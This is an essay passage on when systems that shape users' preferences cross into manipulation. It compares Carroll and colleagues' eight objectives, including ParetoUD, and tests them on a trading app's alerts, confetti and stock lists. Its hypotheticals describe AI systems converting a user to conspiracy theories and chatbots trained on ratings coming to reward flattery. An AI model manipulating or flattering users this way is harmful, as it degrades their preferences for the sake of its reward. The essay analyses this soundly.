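But harmless influence is often hidden. Pettigrew describes a cafeteria that lists its healthy dishes first because people tend to choose the first thing they see. Diners don't notice the effect or weigh any reasons, yet many would be happy with it because they want to eat well. We also pick up our friends' tastes in music without deliberating, and few people would call that manipulation.

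Influence can also be wrong when it is in plain view. Ashton and Franklin argue that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works, though some philosophers think manipulation must be hidden from its target. An app could disclose in its terms of service every detail of how it chooses its notifications and still wear down a customer who has trouble resisting them, because the disclosure would not make them easier to resist.

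### Eight goals for a system

Carroll and colleagues approached the problem as engineers, asking which of a user's preferences a system should try to satisfy if it can change them. They compared eight possible objectives and found that each can either lead the system to influence users in unwanted ways or be too restrictive.

Three of their examples show why. A system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Derek, an example based on Parfit's abandoned ambition, wishes above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she is energized, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired.

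The table shows what the best policy for each objective would do over many steps, if Bob starts with his original outlook and Diana starts tired.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step | Nudges her |
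| Myopic | The person's now, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | Those of one version the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
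| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not affect how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

The real-time, final and myopic objectives rely on preferences that the system may already have influenced. The final objective gives the system the most freedom, because earlier objections don't count. Under it, the system earns a higher reward by converting Bob, even if it takes only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on ratings that people give after reading a reply, which can reward flattery. A myopic system doesn't convert Bob but still chooses clickbait.

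The initial, natural-shifts and privileged objectives instead evaluate everything from a viewpoint that the system can't alter. This removes the reward for making people easier to please, but it can lock in the preferences they already have. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the initial objective will lead it to keep him one and pull him back if he starts to recover. Learning his preferences again later may not help, since he would ask for more of the same. A fixed viewpoint also doesn't stop the system from influencing people. Derek initially wants to become a poet, so a system that serves that preference will make him one and keep him miserable. The natural-shifts objective has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

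Designers could choose, as the privileged objective, the preferences a person would have if she were calm, impartial and fully informed. This would work if they chose correctly. But nobody can consult such a person, so the designers would have to decide for themselves what she would want.

The constrained real-time objective forbids any change to how people's preferences would otherwise have developed. It protects Bob and Derek, but it also rules out a trainer who gets Diana to enjoy exercise or a tutor who gets a student interested in mathematics.

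A formula based only on the numbers can't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because Carroll and colleagues gave both cases exactly the same ones. Anyone who thinks a system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone must be relying on something other than those numbers, such as the value of exercise or the falsehood of conspiracy theories. A broker can't avoid that kind of judgment by collecting more data on its customers' ratings.

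### What every version would accept

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing between a person's different selves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as inaction. If θ stands for a version of the person and EU<sub>θ</sub> for the total reward that this version expects from a policy, the condition is

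EU<sub>θ</sub>(policy) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(inaction) for every reachable θ.

The versions of a person don't have to agree on what is best. Taylor, another hypothetical person, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both think either career is better than staying undecided. An AI system may therefore encourage Taylor toward either one.

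Inaction always meets the condition, which only requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, Pareto efficiency. Among the policies that meet the condition, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any version of the user without making it worse for another. They call the combined objective ParetoUD. It rules out inaction in Taylor's case, but in Bob's and Diana's cases inaction is the only policy that passes. The trainer never nudges Diana, because her tired self rates nudging as worse than inaction.

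Kanwal and Tran object that applying the condition would probably lead to inaction in most real settings. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very conservative, and suggest that if no policy is clearly better than inaction, people should ask whether to build the system at all. That question is reasonable for a new product but less helpful for judging one that millions of people already use and depend on.

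The condition can also be too permissive. Pettigrew's unhappy parent prefers parenthood to a child-free life both before and after adopting, and would still prefer it if he never adopted. A system that talked him into adopting would therefore meet the condition, even though he ends up valuing his life far less. The condition doesn't count this loss because Carroll and colleagues designed it to avoid comparing scores across different versions of a person.

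### A notification, confetti and a list

The table shows what each test would focus on in three features of the trading app: a notification that a stock Denise follows has moved 5%, confetti after a trade, and a list of the day's top movers.

| Test | Price notification | Confetti | Top-movers list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Did she ask for it, or just leave it on? | Did she want trading to feel like a celebration? | Was she looking for stocks to trade? |
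| Later approval | Is she glad of the trades it prompted? | Is she glad it encouraged her, if it did? | Is she glad she bought from it, knowing the results? |
| Preferences without the app | Would the same news have reached her anyway? | Would she enjoy trading as much with a plain receipt? | What would she have seen instead? |
| Meta-preferences | Does she want to become someone who reacts to price moves? | Does she want to enjoy trading more? | Does she want to become interested in volatile stocks? |
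| Manner of influence | Accurate and visible, but it interrupts her | Visible, but gives her no reason to trade | Visible, but she may not notice how it narrows her choice |

The tests give the same result in the easy cases. If an investor asks for an alert, thinks about the news and is later glad to have had it, the alert passes every test. An app fails them all if it interrupts a cautious saver whenever she is likely to act on impulse, and so gives her a taste for volatile stocks that she had asked to avoid, would not otherwise have developed and regrets. The same 5% alert could pass or fail, so the tests have to be applied to a feature's effect on a particular person. That is an argument for letting customers choose their alerts when they join, rather than having them turn off the ones they don't want.

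If preference changes are judged by how they are brought about, the confetti animation in trading apps looks worst because it contains no information. Yet researchers have not shown that confetti alone makes people trade more, let alone that it changes what they want. If it has no effect, there is no preference change to object to. A friend who says "well done" after someone's first investment also gives no new information, but the friend doesn't usually earn money when that person invests again.

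By contrast, the app's list of stocks has the best evidence of an effect on what real customers bought, but attention could explain that effect without any change in preferences. In that case, none of these tests of preference change would apply. Customers could still object on grounds of harm and conflicts of interest that the broker had steered them toward poor investments. The baseline also matters a lot here, because an app has to display stocks in some order and any order can affect what people buy.

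It would be hard for any of the three to meet the standard of unambiguous desirability. The app without the feature would be a natural choice for "inaction", and the feature would then fail if even one version of Denise preferred that app. Even an alert she could switch on herself might fail, because Denise in January might prefer that her later selves not have the option. People who join a casino's self-exclusion list have that kind of preference.

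Researchers don't know whether any of the three features changes preferences, what customers would have said about such a change in advance, or whether customers would still approve after seeing their losses and learning why the broker designed the feature as it did. Research could supply some of these facts, which would settle many cases on which the tests agree, but not a case like the happy parent's, where people who know all the facts still disagree.

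### Adults who enjoy trading

Many people trade because they enjoy it. An adult may spend money on trading losses just as she might on concert tickets, and regulators don't require concerts to be a good investment. On this view, an app that makes trading more enjoyable has improved its product, and critics who call the result manipulation are presenting their own tastes as concern for the customer.

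One reply is that the app may have created the enjoyment. If notifications and animations gave Denise her taste for trading, the broker can't defend them by pointing out that she now enjoys it, just as Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories doesn't justify the system that converted him.

This reply is right that enjoying something doesn't justify whatever caused the enjoyment, but it doesn't show that the enjoyment is worthless. Nearly every adult pleasure began with someone else's influence, often a seller's. A person who learned to love wine at a vineyard's free tasting really does love wine. Parfit's shift away from poetry also suggests that people can replace one interest with another without their judgment getting worse. If Denise used to like television and now likes trading, and never thought trading was wrong, her new hobby needs no special defense.

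Trading differs from most hobbies because its costs are harder to see. Someone who takes up wine knows the price of each bottle, but a trader who is losing money can easily believe she is skilled enough to profit. The argument from enjoyment is therefore strongest for a customer who knows roughly what trading costs her and would pay that much for the fun of it. A broker could help her see the cost by showing her once a year how her account performed against an index fund.

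The argument also requires that the customer enjoys trading. In the four-week chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If trading apps had the same effect, a customer might trade more each month while enjoying it less, so the increase in her trading would not be evidence that she enjoyed it. Brokers can count her trades, but they would have to ask her whether she still enjoys them.
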